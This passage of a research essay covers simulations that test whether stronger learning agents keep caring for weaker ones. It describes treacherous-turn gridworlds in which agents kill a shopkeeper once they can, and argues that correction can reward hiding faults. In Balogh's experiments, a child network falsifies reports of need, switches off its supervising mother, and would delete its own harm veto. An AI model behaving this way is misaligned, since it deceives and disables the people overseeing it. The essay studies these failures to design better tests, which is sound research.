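The required weight is 0.5 when k is 1, 0.9 when k is 9 and 0.99 when k is 99, and it approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as k grows. One reason for this assumption is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. Mohseni further assumes that the value of resources keeps rising with capability. An AI whose goals were easy to satisfy would be more like the rich agent in the first version of the example.

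### Finding the price at which help stops

Growth can change the price of care, so the designer also needs a way to change the price without changing the agent's power. The designer can charge a toll on each delivery or lengthen the path to the dependent. To find the price at which the agent stops helping, the designer can try 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, then test prices between the last one at which it helps and the first at which it stops. The agent in the example would stop at 5 points.

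Repeating this at several power gaps can show whether an agent helps less because its drive is weaker or because helping requires giving up more points. Suppose the agent becomes ten times as productive and stops helping at the usual distance from its dependent. If it would still give up as many as 5 points for a shorter trip, its drive is intact and helping now requires giving up more points than before. If it will now give up only 2 points for the same relief, it is behaving as if its weight had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. Balogh's mother-and-child experiment tests for a similar threshold by raising the child's own reward.

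Sometimes the designer needs helping to reduce an agent's reward by the same amount however wealthy the agent is. With a logarithmic reward, giving 1 unit out of 10 lowers the reward as much as giving 10 out of 100, so the agent has to give up a fixed share of its store. It also helps to vary the weight on the drive to care, since too much concern for others can cause problems. When Sanyal did this with homeostatic coupling, the helper's own losses rose sharply at the largest weight.

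Economists have used this method on people. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. When a token was worth 3 points to the student and 1 to the stranger, for example, the price of giving the stranger one point was 3 points. The researchers varied both the price, from a quarter of a point to 4 points, and the number of tokens, so they could separate the effect of price from that of wealth. They also randomized the order of the choices for each student, which an experiment on learning agents should copy if earlier prices might influence later choices.

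Students passed on an average of 37% of their tokens when the price was a quarter of a point, 17% to 24% when it was 1 point, and 8.5% when it was 4 points. Not every student cut back gradually as the price rose. About 23% always kept everything. About 6% assigned the tokens to whichever person they were worth more to, so they switched from giving everything to giving nothing as the price rose past 1 point.

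Another 14% always made the two payoffs equal, which meant giving away more tokens when tokens were worth more to them and less to the stranger. If 40 tokens are worth 1 point each to the giver and 3 to the stranger, the giver has to pass on 10 of them to make the payoffs equal. If the values are reversed, the giver has to pass on 30. An artificial agent that behaved like this would be following a different rule from one that puts a fixed weight on the other's welfare. An average over many agents would hide the difference, so the designer should plot each agent separately.

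Some animals also have a limit of this kind. When a lever that gives a rat food also shocks a neighbouring rat, rats tend to shift towards a harmless lever, even if it gives only half as much food. In the same experiment, they didn't reliably shift when the harmless lever gave a third as much.

### When the strong can take and the weak can leave

The study of bullies by Foley and colleagues varies force and the freedom to leave, and in one version lets power grow with success. Its 20 agents met in pairs over a million rounds, and the researchers repeated each simulation 200 times. If both agents gave way, each got 0.6 points. If only one gave way, it got 0.4 points and the aggressor got 1. In a fight, the higher-ranked agent got f points and the other got none.

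When agents meet at random, the mathematics shows how the number of bullies grows once f passes 0.4. In a population of N agents, the agent of rank i does best to fight everybody if

i < (1 − 0.4/f) × (N − 1) + 1.

With 20 agents, that means the top four when f is 0.5 and about the top ten when f is 0.76. At 0.76, an agent near the bottom is so likely to meet a bully that it does best by always giving way, so the convention collapses. A single threshold for the strongest agent therefore doesn't show what happens to the other agents.

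When agents could choose whom to visit, the weak even became richer than the strong. Agents learned to visit those they outranked and take the larger share, so the lowest-ranked agent got many visits. It gave way every time and earned 0.4 points per visit. It prospered because it never lost anything by giving way, but a dependent whose food others were taking would.

In the version where ranks depended on past payoffs, the researchers updated the ranks every 1,000 rounds. Agents rose and fell in cycles, and each spent about the same amount of time at every rank. Around 11% of meetings were fights, compared with 31% when ranks were fixed and agents met at random. But when the researchers subtracted a large enough amount from the payoffs for each meeting before working out the ranks, the cycles disappeared, because agents that gave way could no longer build up enough payoff to rise.

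The cycles also took longer when agents were slow to change partners. With f at 0.4 and partner learning at a hundredth of the normal speed, a quarter of the simulations had cycles longer than the full million rounds. A shorter experiment could easily make a bully look permanent when it would have fallen later.

People who can choose their partners don't always protect the weak in this way. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, put 336 people in groups of eight and made some of them richer, more productive or both. When people could choose partners for a shared investment, those who were both rich and productive paired up with each other in 73% of rounds. Those who were neither ended up together in 67% of rounds, although they wanted this in only 17%. They earned less than similar people who were assigned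 partners, and the gap between rich and poor widened.

The weak agents in Foley and colleagues' simulation were popular because others could take from them, while people in the experiment by Stallen and colleagues wanted partners who could contribute. A dependent with nothing to take and nothing to contribute would probably be left alone to starve in both cases.

### When agents earn different rewards

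In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied how unequal power affects social drives by changing two standard games for learning agents. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent pick up coins of both colours. Normally an agent gets 1 point for any coin and loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. In the unequal version, one agent got 1.5 points per coin and lost 3 when the other took one of its colour, while the second agent got 0.5 and lost 1.

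In Harvest, ten agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough are left nearby. Agents can also zap each other, which removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Five agents got 1.5 points per apple and five got 0.5. Another version gave some agents a wider zap. In a version of Coins, when one agent took the other's coin, only coins of the taker's colour appeared for 25 steps.

The researchers tested two existing social drives. One is inequity aversion, which subtracts points from an agent's reward for being behind others and for being ahead of them:

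reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

The designer sets the weights α and β, and the comparison uses a running total in which recent rewards count more. The other drive, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the others' average differs from a target, which was equality in these experiments.

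Inequity aversion and social value orientation both worked in the equal versions of the games, although social value orientation did less well in Coins. Both ran into trouble when the agents were unequal. In Harvest, low-reward agents with inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the apples. The researchers had used the settings that worked best in the equal game, an α of 3 and a β of 0.05, so being behind counted 60 times as much as being ahead. Nearly all the pressure therefore fell on the weaker agents, who could do little about the difference. With social value orientation, the low-reward agents zapped the high-reward ones in particular, because removing them narrowed the gap and so satisfied the drive for equality.

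Demir and colleagues corrected the drives in three ways. They measured each agent's success against its own range, from the lowest to the highest running total it had reached so far. They gave the social drive a larger weight in advantaged agents, 1.5 times as large as in low-reward agents in Harvest and three times as large in Coins. They also had agents learn how others were doing from those they could see, instead of giving every agent this information about all the others. Over ten trials of each version, agents with the corrected drives cooperated more and learned to do so faster. In Coins with unequal rewards and corrected inequity aversion, both agents collected only their own coins. In Harvest, low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones. The researchers tested the three corrections only in combination, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

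Giving stronger agents a larger weight is a promising way to sustain care as the power gap grows. In the productivity example, a weight that rose from 0.5 to more than 2 would have kept the agent helping at 10 points per step. But the researchers chose these weights by hand for agents whose advantages never changed. An agent that became stronger than its makers would need a weight that rose with its strength or was large enough from the start.

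Measuring success against an agent's own range is more problematic. Suppose a dependent's running total has never gone above 1 and a strong agent's has reached 100. When each is at its own maximum, both score 1, and the corrected drive registers no inequality. This is sensible for judging whether two agents are cooperating equally well, but it could hide a shortage from an agent that should notice when somebody has too little.

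### Why mutual gain is not yet care

Cooperation in these games benefits the strong as well as the weak. In Coins, if both agents take every coin they can reach and each gets half of them, each agent's gains and penalties average out to zero. If they take only their own colour, the high-reward agent earns an average of 0.75 points for each coin that appears, and the low-reward agent 0.25. Two selfish agents would choose to do this if they could make a binding agreement.

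Comparing agents with a selfish control isn't enough to show that they care. Demir and colleagues' plain agents never learned to leave each other's coins alone, so the corrected drives made a difference. But the strong agent ended up better off with the drive than without it, so its restraint doesn't count as care. Mohseni similarly distinguishes exchange mutualism, which would still benefit both people and AI if the AI cared nothing for people, from care mutualism, which would not.

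Borah's kings show how self-interest can look like restraint. In the example runs where the pool survived to the end, kings running on GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. Taking $3 earned the king 1 point, while leaving it in the pool earned 0.75 points immediately and usually meant a larger pool in the next round. In the last round, the king had no future pool to protect, so it scored more by taking the money.

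To turn Coins into a test of care, a designer could stop the low-reward agent from taking the other's coins. The high-reward agent would then gain nothing by holding back. Each time it left a coin for its partner, it would give up 1.5 points, while the partner would avoid a 1-point penalty and could earn 0.5 by collecting the coin. Since the partner's benefit could also total 1.5 points, the high-reward agent would need to put a weight of at least 1 on its partner's welfare to leave the coin. If the designer raised the high-reward agent's reward tenfold, to 15 points per coin, without changing what the coin was worth to its partner, the weight would have to be at least 10.

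## When the agent outgrows the one that raised it

In Coins and Harvest, no agent has raised another. A designer can add that history by having the stronger agent start out as the weaker one. A caregiver feeds it, teaches it and corrects its mistakes until the learner can do more than the caregiver. If the caregiver then disappears, the simulation tests whether the learner still does what it learned when nobody enforces it. If the caregiver stays but can no longer teach or punish, the simulation tests whether the learner still treats it well. If the caregiver can no longer feed itself, the learner can look after it or let it starve.

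The designer should record the caregiver's own score on the learner's tasks to show when the learner overtook it and by how much. It also helps to include a stranger with the same need as the caregiver. If the learner helps both equally, it has learned to help more generally, but if it helps only its caregiver, it may have formed a bond or may just have a habit of going to the agent that used to bring food.

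### A learner that overtakes its parent

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, trained an agent that clearly outperformed its teacher, or "parent". In unfamiliar surroundings the agent pauses, proposes two actions and lets the parent choose one or reject both. In familiar surroundings it records clips of its behaviour, and the parent picks the better of two. At first each clip shows a single action, so the agent mostly copies its parent's judgement. The clips then get longer, so a parent who would never have thought of a move can still see that it led to a better result.

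In one test, the learner watered plants that dried out at random. Its parent's strategy watered about two plants in a ten-step episode. The learner watered more than twice as many, nearly matching an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which watered more than five.

Frye and Feige tested what agents do without the parent in a different world, where a supervisor penalised them for taking a shortcut across a forbidden square. They trained the agents with the supervisor present, then removed both the supervisor and the penalty. In 100 trials, no agent took the shortcut, although four walked into a wall. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents were no longer learning and so could not discover that the shortcut had become safe. The parent was also a program that gave perfect feedback, and neither world contained anybody who needed looking after.

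### The treacherous turn

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (Armstrong, 2016) turns this into a small game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. An agent wants hearts, and a shopkeeper who wants crystals gives it a heart from a machine for each crystal it brings. The agent could get more hearts by operating the machine itself, so the shopkeeper surrounds the machine with ice and keeps a button that kills the agent and resets it. But the agent needs a bow to break the ice around some of the crystals, and it can also use the bow to kill the shopkeeper.

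The shopkeeper feeds and corrects the agent, much as a caregiver would. Armstrong points out that a weak agent has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so its cooperation isn't evidence that it is safe. The ice and the button, meant as precautions, also make killing the shopkeeper first the agent's best plan, when it could otherwise have walked to the machine.

Armstrong also argues that correcting agents can lead them to hide bad behavior. If agents collect crystals faster by being rude to others, and the shopkeeper shuts down any agent it notices being rude, the most successful agents will be those whose rudeness is hardest to detect. Over many generations, this could produce agents that are good at hiding much more dangerous aims, even if none started out with a motive to deceive.

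Trazzi (2018), in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*, built a working version. Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100 steps, the agent's arrows kill the shopkeeper half the time, and it loses 10 points for each failed shot. After that it gets a bow that never fails. The agent gains 1 point for a heart and loses 100 for using the machine while the shopkeeper is alive. With the first bow, it fails once on average before killing the shopkeeper, so it loses about 10 points to gain a heart worth 1. The second bow removes almost all of that loss. After 2,000 episodes, the agent delivered crystals for the first half of each episode and killed the shopkeeper in the second half.

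The agent behaved well only while it faced punishment. Trazzi acknowledged that it had neither modelled the shopkeeper nor concealed anything. It had also killed the shopkeeper many times during training, whereas a real treacherous turn would have to work the first time. One commenter wanted the agent's ability to grow gradually instead of all at once when it got a weapon. Trazzi expected that such an agent would still behave well up to some threshold and then turn on the shopkeeper.

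In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) confirmed the result for Trazzi's simple learner, which had memorised a sequence of moves. Neural networks in a more varied version of the game did not turn on the shopkeeper, because once they had learned to deliver crystals, they stopped exploring and never found out that killing him earned more. A researcher could easily mistake this for loyalty. Before concluding that a strong agent cares, a designer should force it to neglect its dependents a few times, so that it experiences the gain, and then see whether it goes back to helping.

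### Balogh's water world

The agent in Trazzi's game had no social drive, so nothing was left to restrain it once punishment failed. Balogh tried to give a learner, the child network, a social drive that would last. He suggests picturing a child who is playing a video game when somebody asks for a glass of water. The simulated world contains a few people, at first Anna and Béla. When none of them is waiting for water, there is a 50% chance at each step that somebody asks for it, and the child network has two steps to bring it. The network can give water, work on its own task, or do a faster version of the task that earns 1 point more but uses up the time for helping. The water is sometimes poisoned, and the network can also swap it for clean water.

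The child gets R = 3 points in thanks for serving clean water, so even a selfish child might help when its own task is worth little. The trials are informative when the task is worth much more than the thanks, and Balogh raised the task's value as high as 60 points per step.

Balogh first proved that some learners can't learn to care. If nothing in an agent's reward or training depends on what happens to the thirsty person, relabelling every harm as a benefit wouldn't change what the agent learns. Somebody therefore has to supply the concern, and Balogh's program does this with a fixed list that grades poisoning 0, a missed request 0.2 and anything harmless 1. The child learns a "measure of acceptability" that scores each possible action between 0 and 1. When the child acts, a veto removes every action that scores below one half. If all of them do, only the highest-scoring ones remain. The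 child then picks the remaining action that is best for its own reward.

The mother network is present only during the child's upbringing. When the child proposes a harmful action, the mother calls STOP, which ends the child's attempt and any further reward from it. The simulation then runs the mother's correct action, so the thirsty person still gets help. The child's measure learns to reproduce the mother's judgements.

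If the mother only corrected the child's mistakes, the child would keep both its own reward and the thanks for her work, so neglect would always be the better choice. Under STOP, neglect is never the better choice. In the simulation, children under STOP learned to help after very few mistakes and went on helping when their own task was worth 4 points, more than the thanks. Children whose mistakes the mother only corrected did not learn to help.

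The mother also has to judge actions the child never tries. One version of the mother, trained mainly on what the child did, had an error of about one in a million on that behaviour, but 13% to 27% across all situations and actions. It looked almost perfect because the child rarely did anything that would have exposed the mother's errors. A child that later gained new abilities or incentives might well expose them.

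### Why a penalty fails

A more familiar way to prevent harm is to subtract a penalty c from the child's reward. Let r be the reward for its own task. If it serves the thirsty person, it gets R. If it ignores the request, it gets r − c. It therefore prefers to ignore the request when

r − c > R, which means r > R + c.

With R = 3, penalties of 1, 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 stop working once the child's own reward exceeds 4, 6, 13, 103 and 1,003, respectively. A larger penalty only raises the threshold. Multiplying the value of harmful actions by a fraction has the same weakness. If the child counts harmful actions at half their value, a single bonus of more than 36 points makes harm worthwhile. At a hundredth, it takes a bonus of about 3,400.

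A penalty does work if the child's rewards have a known limit. Suppose no action can be worth more than M points to the child or less than −M. A permitted action is worth at least −M and a forbidden one at most M − c, so any penalty c above 2M keeps the child from choosing harm. But an agent that keeps finding more valuable things to do may have no such limit. The same problem affects a sympathy term with a fixed weight, as in the earlier productivity example. A veto works however valuable a forbidden action becomes, because the child never compares that action with the others.

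### Judging what an action leads to

A veto depends on the quality of the judgement behind it. Suppose that Anna is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child swaps the water now, it can serve her safely on the next step. If it does its own task instead, nothing bad happens yet, so a measure of immediate harm alone gives this the top grade of 1. But on the next step the child can only poison her or let the deadline pass.

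Balogh's solution is to score each action by the worst harm it makes unavoidable:

acceptability of an action = the lower of (its grade now) and (the best acceptability still available afterwards).

If several situations could follow, the calculation uses the least favourable one. Doing the task has a grade of 1 now, but the best action available afterwards scores 0.2, so the task scores 0.2 and the veto removes it. Swapping the water scores 1. In one comparison, Balogh ran a child whose veto judged only immediate harm. Out of 162 starting situations, it let somebody down unnecessarily in 18, all of them cases of this kind.

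This problem also affected the first large test, which Balogh had pre-registered and which failed. The test removed the mother and put the child among two familiar people and two strangers, while its own reward rose from 2 to 60. At that stage the measure was still learning from immediate grades. Four of the five runs ended with no avoidable harm, but in the fifth the child kept putting off requests when the water was poisoned. One pass mark was also impossible to meet, because some runs began with poisoned water and one step left. Without the veto, the child in three of the five runs was still poisoning people out of habit at the end of the first phase, although its measure scored poisoning correctly.

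Balogh then pre-registered another test with a measure that accounted for later consequences. The agent's own reward again rose to 60 after the mother left. In all five runs, harm stayed at the unavoidable level, and the veto never permitted an action it should have blocked.

### Care under further learning

Balogh also tested whether the child would lose its care as a side effect of learning something else. The child learned a second task using the same hidden layer that it used to judge harm. It now also had to answer people without using a harmful word. Balogh deliberately trained the network so that harmful and harmless answers looked alike to it.

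Without protection, the judgements got worse in all three networks Balogh trained. One permitted harmful speech in 18 cases, and the other two sometimes forbade every action, which leaves people without help. A protected network accepted a change only if it could still recover every required judgement with a safety margin. Otherwise it tried a smaller change or made none. The three protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

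That number covers 162 starting situations with each of the three networks, and an episode lasts at most two actions. These are all the situations in which somebody is waiting in small worlds of two to four people. The result is therefore a complete check of those worlds, but it can't be used to estimate how often such a child would cause harm in a larger one. To achieve it, the networks also gave up much of their own reward, which averaged about 23 points per episode, compared with 69 for a child without a veto.

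Bad advice could also weaken the judgement. Balogh mixed the correct lessons with those from a source that always reported that everything was fine. The child's decisions stayed correct as long as this source had less than three eighths of the weight. At 40%, the veto began to permit neglect after 27 updates. At this and higher weights, the child took another 129 to 535 updates to start choosing wrongly more than one time in a thousand, because it first had to discover that neglect was now allowed. A researcher who watched only the child's behaviour would therefore have noticed the problem late.

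### More to gain, but hardly more power

These trials show that care can persist when neglect becomes more rewarding. They did not measure whether the child could do more than the mother, so they don't show whether care persists once the child outgrows her. Frye and Feige measured a learner overtaking its parent, but their learner had nobody to care for. An obvious next step is to combine the two designs.

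Balogh did give the child one new kind of power, the ability to hide a thirsty person's need. Hiding earned as much reward as the fast version of the child's own task. One child had learned from reports of what happened, which hiding falsified. It hid the need on almost every step, and the reported harm was zero while the real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. Another child, which judged actions by the person's actual state, caused only unavoidable harm. The first child's behavior fits Armstrong's argument that correcting only visible faults can reward concealment. Even the second child would be unreliable if it could fake both the report and the person's relief.

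The child also had a lot of help in recognising need. Balogh hand-sorted every combination of situation and action into 27 roles by whether somebody was waiting, how much time was left, whether the water was clean and what the action would do. The roles ignore names, so a measure that had learned them with two people worked unchanged with 128. An earlier child that had learned about Anna and Béla by name failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases.

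But the roles fail when they leave out something in the world. If two people are thirsty and two steps remain, the child has to start serving at once. The old roles include only one of them, so they allow the child to do its own task first, and someone is left thirsty. The guarantees also require a correct model of what each action leads to. An AI in the real world would have to work out both the needs and the consequences for itself.

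### The child that disables its mother

In a separate analysis, Balogh gave the child a way to switch the mother off during its upbringing. Doing so uses up one step, after which the child can work on its own task forever without interruption. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, this is worth γr/(1 − γ), or 19r. The child's other option, when a request has one step left, is to serve it for R points and continue under the mother's supervision. If p is the chance of a new request, the two are equally good when

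R/r = γ³p/(1 − γ + γp) = 0.8165 for γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5.

Below that ratio of care reward to own reward, the child does best by switching the mother off. If thanks are worth 3 points, the ratio falls that low once the child's own task is worth more than about 3.67. When the task is worth 6, switching the mother off is worth 114 points, and keeping the mother on and serving the request is worth about 104. In simulations with that value, every child under STOP often switched the mother off. Children whose mistakes the mother corrected hardly ever did, but only because the mother was doing their work for them.

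STOP therefore teaches the child well but gives it a reason to get rid of its teacher. To remove that reason, the reward for helping would have to grow as fast as the child's own reward. The child's measure doesn't protect the mother, because the mother never gets thirsty and disabling it isn't on the list of harms. The child could therefore disable the mother while still looking after everyone it was raised to look after.

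### Care or constraint?

There is a good case that Balogh's child cares. When its own task is worth 60 points, it gives up far more than the 3 points of thanks it receives, so its help fits the definition of care used here. It also responds to what people need. Nobody showed it how to replace poisoned water, but it worked out that this would help. Good parents wouldn't let a baby go thirsty for the sake of a game, however enjoyable, and few people would call that a lack of love. Balogh also shows that a veto isn't the only way to get this behaviour. If the child converts the value of every permitted action to a number between 1 and 2, and that of every forbidden one to a number between 0 and 1, it makes the same choices, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it obeys a prohibition or has an overriding preference.

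The case against saying that the child cares about Anna is that the part of it that chooses between actions ranks them only by the child's own reward. The veto then removes some of them. When bad advice led the veto to permit neglect, the child neglected Anna, and harm rose to the level of a child with no measure. An agent that cared about Anna would not have neglected her when the veto allowed it.

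If it can alter its own code, an agent with sympathy has a reason to keep that sympathy, but Balogh's child seems to have no such reason to keep its veto. The veto's measure depends on whether a harmless course of action would still be available, not on whether the child would take it. If the child removed the veto while nobody was waiting, every harmless action would still be available, so the removal would get a perfect score. The child would then remove the veto to increase its own reward, which was three times as high without one. Balogh's theorems assume that the veto is protected from change, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it.

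The veto is therefore more accurately called a "constraint" in an AI that might rewrite itself. It can still be useful because sympathy has the opposite weakness. An agent may want to keep its sympathy, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. A designer could give one agent both and test whether sympathy stops it from removing the veto.

### When the caregiver is the one in need

Simulations of care for older relatives usually leave this question out. *Social and Child Care Provision in Kinship Networks* (Gostoli and Silverman, 2020) simulates UK families in which agents look after relatives or pay for private care, depending on their health, work, money and distance from the person in need. Such a model can help governments plan for care shortages, but it can't show whether agents would become willing to help, because the modellers built that willingness in.

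Economists have another explanation for why people support the old. *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly* (2024) cites work showing that transfers within families can be self-enforcing under some conditions. For example, adults might support their parents because their own children will later support them only if they do, so the repayment comes from the children rather than the parents. To rule out this explanation in a simulation, a designer can make sure that the strong agent never grows old, or that no younger agent can see how it treated its caregiver.

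*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) reports a much grimmer result. Its simulation rewarded agents for the number of copies of their genes in the living population, and for copies that would be alive after their own death. Agents gathered food on a grid, could reproduce between the ages of 5 and 40, and died at about 50. They could also attack a neighbour, and if the neighbour died, the attacker got half of its food.

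The agents first learned to survive, then to reproduce, and then to recognise their relatives and mostly leave them alone. Finally, the old, infertile agents began to let younger relatives eat them. Abrantes and colleagues describe this as a system for inheriting wealth. An agent needed more than 20 units of food to have a child, so one with 12 units that ate an old relative with 20 would have 22 and could reproduce. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family, that family became smaller, whereas blocking them before the old had learned to give themselves up made the family larger.

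Family members in this world were genetically identical, so the reward function counted a relative's survival as much as the agent's own. The old died anyway, because the function counted lives, and a young agent could add more. A social drive that adds up everybody's welfare could also sacrifice a former caregiver, even if the drive had a very large weight. To protect the caregiver, the drive has to respond to the caregiver's own condition, and no gain to others should offset the caregiver's loss.

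None of these simulations tests whether a learner with a social drive would feed the agent that raised it. Balogh's world could test this with a small change, by letting the mother become thirsty after she has raised the child. Because the 27 roles ignore names, the child should bring her water as it would for Cili, treating its former caregiver no better or worse than a stranger.

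## Measuring care and telling it apart from control

A researcher has to measure both how well a dependent is doing and how much it can still do for itself, because a strong agent can keep a dependent fed, safe and quiet while deciding everything about how it lives. If Balogh's child brought its thirsty mother a glass of water, a researcher could record that as help even if the child had also locked her in her room.

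### What to record

Suppose two strong agents each look after one dependent on a large open floor. Both bring food whenever their dependent is hungry. One lets its dependent wander, while the other builds a pen of four squares around its dependent so that it always knows where to take the food. Invented results for the two might look like this.

| Measure | Formula | Open floor | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
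| Helping rate | occasions on which the agent helps ÷ occasions on which the dependent needs help and the agent can give it | 100% | 100% |
| Delay | average steps from need to help, counting each unmet need as the longest wait allowed | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| Stopping price | highest price of care at which the helping rate is still at least one half | 5 points | 5 points |
| Survival | steps the dependent lives ÷ steps in the trial | 100% | 100% |
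| Growth | share of its food the dependent can find alone at the end − share at the start | 0.4 | 0 |
| Choice | log₂ of the number of squares the dependent can reach in 3 steps | log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

A researcher who measured only how often and how quickly the agents helped, how much they would give up before they stopped, and whether their dependents survived would conclude that the agents cared equally. The agents differ in how much their dependents grow and how much choice those dependents have. The penned dependent grows less because it can't practise finding food, and it has fewer places to go. Choice is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of places a dependent can go.

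If the second agent's social drive depends only on the dependent's energy, it has no reason to leave the dependent free. It will then build the pen even if it doesn't want control for its own sake and the pen saves only a step or two per delivery. An equal partner could refuse to go in.

A pen sometimes protects the dependent. Suppose a hazard outside the pen kills a free dependent once every 100,000 steps on average. About 98% of free dependents would then survive a trial of 2,000 steps, compared with all of the penned ones, and an agent that cared only about survival would lock its dependent in to gain those two percentage points. To measure overprotection, the designer can vary the hazard and record the risk at which the agent closes the pen. An agent that closes it when there is no hazard is not doing so for safety.

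The simpler measures can also mislead. An agent that hands over food at every step has a perfect helping rate even if it never notices hunger, so the researcher should also record how often it helps when nobody needs anything. If "can give it" meant "happens to be nearby", an agent could escape blame by wandering out of reach, so that condition should depend on what the agent could have done. The delay formula includes unmet needs so that ignored dependents count against the agent. If an agent helps one dependent after 2 steps and ignores another for the full 100, its average delay is 51 steps, but it would be 2 if the researcher counted only the need it met.

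### Soothing the signal

A hungry baby may stop crying when given either food or a dummy, so an agent that only wants the crying to stop has no reason to prefer the food. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Dan Batson similarly distinguishes altruistic motivation by its ultimate goal, which is the other person's welfare rather than some benefit to the helper. In a 1981 experiment, Batson and colleagues had volunteers watch a woman who seemed to be getting electric shocks. They led some volunteers to see her as similar to themselves and others to see her as different. When volunteers could easily stop watching, most of those led to see her as different left, while most of those led to see her as similar offered to take her place.

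A simulation can give an agent an easy way out too. In the grid where Yoshida and Man had helpers read their partners' faces, the expression depended only on the partner's energy, so the helper couldn't improve the face without feeding the partner. A designer could add a cheap sedative that makes a hungry partner look well fed. The researcher would then compare

fall in apparent need − fall in actual need,

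with both on the same scale. Feeding lowers both, so the difference is about zero. A sedative that cuts apparent hunger from 0.8 to 0 and leaves actual hunger at 0.8 gives a difference of 0.8.

If the researcher counted every silenced cry as help, the sedating agent would have a perfect helping rate until its dependent starved. The program stores the dependent's real energy, so the researcher should calculate the helping rate from that. Balogh's child that hid people's thirst would have passed a test based on reports but failed one based on how thirsty people actually were.

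### Keeping the dependent dependent

An agent can meet a need every time it arises and never help the dependent to meet it alone. This can happen through mere short-sightedness. Suppose each meal costs the agent 1 point, the dependent needs one every 33 steps, and teaching it to feed itself would cost 10 points once. Teaching pays for itself after ten meals. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, all future meals together cost the agent only

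1/(1 − 0.99³³) ≈ 3.5 points

in present value, so it goes on feeding. With a discount factor of 0.999 the meals cost about 31 points, and it teaches.

A badly designed drive can also give an agent a reason to keep its dependents needy. If the agent gets 3 points for each rescue and loses none for the hunger that came before, it gets fewer points once a dependent learns to feed itself. Yoshida and Man's reward avoids this because an increase in the partner's hunger lowers the helper's reward about as much as the later relief raises it. A drive for approval could bring the problem back if dependents thank the agent for every meal. The designer can test this by removing the thanks and seeing whether the agent starts teaching dependents to feed themselves.

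In the data, the helping rate is high while growth stays near zero in a dependent that could have learned. To know what it could have learned, the researcher needs a comparison, such as a scripted helper that feeds the dependent just as well and lets it practise. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation for chatbots that offer emotional support, scoring them on supportiveness, support for the user's autonomy, risk of dependency and risk of coercion. Its conversations are synthetic and other models do most of the scoring, but separate scores are a good idea because a high score for supportiveness can't then offset a high risk of dependency.

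### Caring for the wrong things

An agent may care a great deal, but not about the beings its designers intended. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says an AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or might spend resources that people needed on the "welfare" of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks that humans have innate detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ about cases in between, such as flies. Someone may regard bees as automatons, then come to feel that they matter after reading a blog post or seeing friends change their minds.

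A designer can look for both errors by adding dolls that have faces but no needs, and real dependents that have needs but no faces. The researcher then records

missed needs = needs the agent ignores ÷ needs it could have met, for each kind of dependent, and
misplaced help = meals given to dolls ÷ all meals given.

Suppose dependents with faces need six meals, faceless ones need another six, and the agent gives six meals to the first group and four to dolls. It has met every need of the dependents with faces and none of the needs of the faceless ones, and 40% of its help went to dolls. Its overall helping rate is 50%, which could be mistaken for moderate neglect of everybody. Food should be scarce in this test, since an agent with plenty of food could feed every doll without depriving anyone.

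If an artificial agent shut out sufferers to spare itself discomfort, as people sometimes do, it might stop recognising some dependents when care became more demanding. It would then miss more needs as the demands grew, and would keep missing more for a while after they eased, because it had come to see those dependents differently.

What counts as an error depends on what the designers wanted. Byrnes leans towards an AI tuned to care specifically about people, which would treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He expects that people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Animals would then depend on that limited kindness, which would protect them much less than an AI that cared about them itself.

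### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2026), in *The Shepherd Test*, propose a test of how a superintelligent agent treats weaker ones. The three IBM researchers take their model from people's treatment of animals, which includes affection for pets and the slaughter of livestock. An earlier version, *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), gives the strong agent four scores between 0 and 1:

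- **Instrumental use (I):** how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals.
- **Control (C):** how far it determines what they do.
- **Care (K):** how much it provides for them without direct benefit to itself.
- **Self-preservation (P):** how much priority it gives to its own survival.

To pass, the agent must reach a threshold on every score. The thresholds for I, C and P are well above 0.5. The threshold for K lies between two unspecified limits, α and β, which the researchers call "bounded care".

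Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for use, control and self-preservation and 0.3 for care. An agent that scores 0.9 on the first three and 0.3 on care passes, while an agent that scores 0.95 on care but hardly uses or controls anyone fails. An agent that passes is therefore dominant, but not necessarily kind.

The researchers do this because they are looking for a threshold of intelligence that they call potentially dangerous. They think an agent reaches it when it can nurture, manipulate and use weaker agents while securing its own survival. Cooperation alone doesn't qualify. They require self-preservation because an agent with nothing at stake faces no dilemma, so its choices reveal little about its morals. That is a good argument for giving the strong agent something to lose, but a designer can do that by making care require a sacrifice, without giving points for control.

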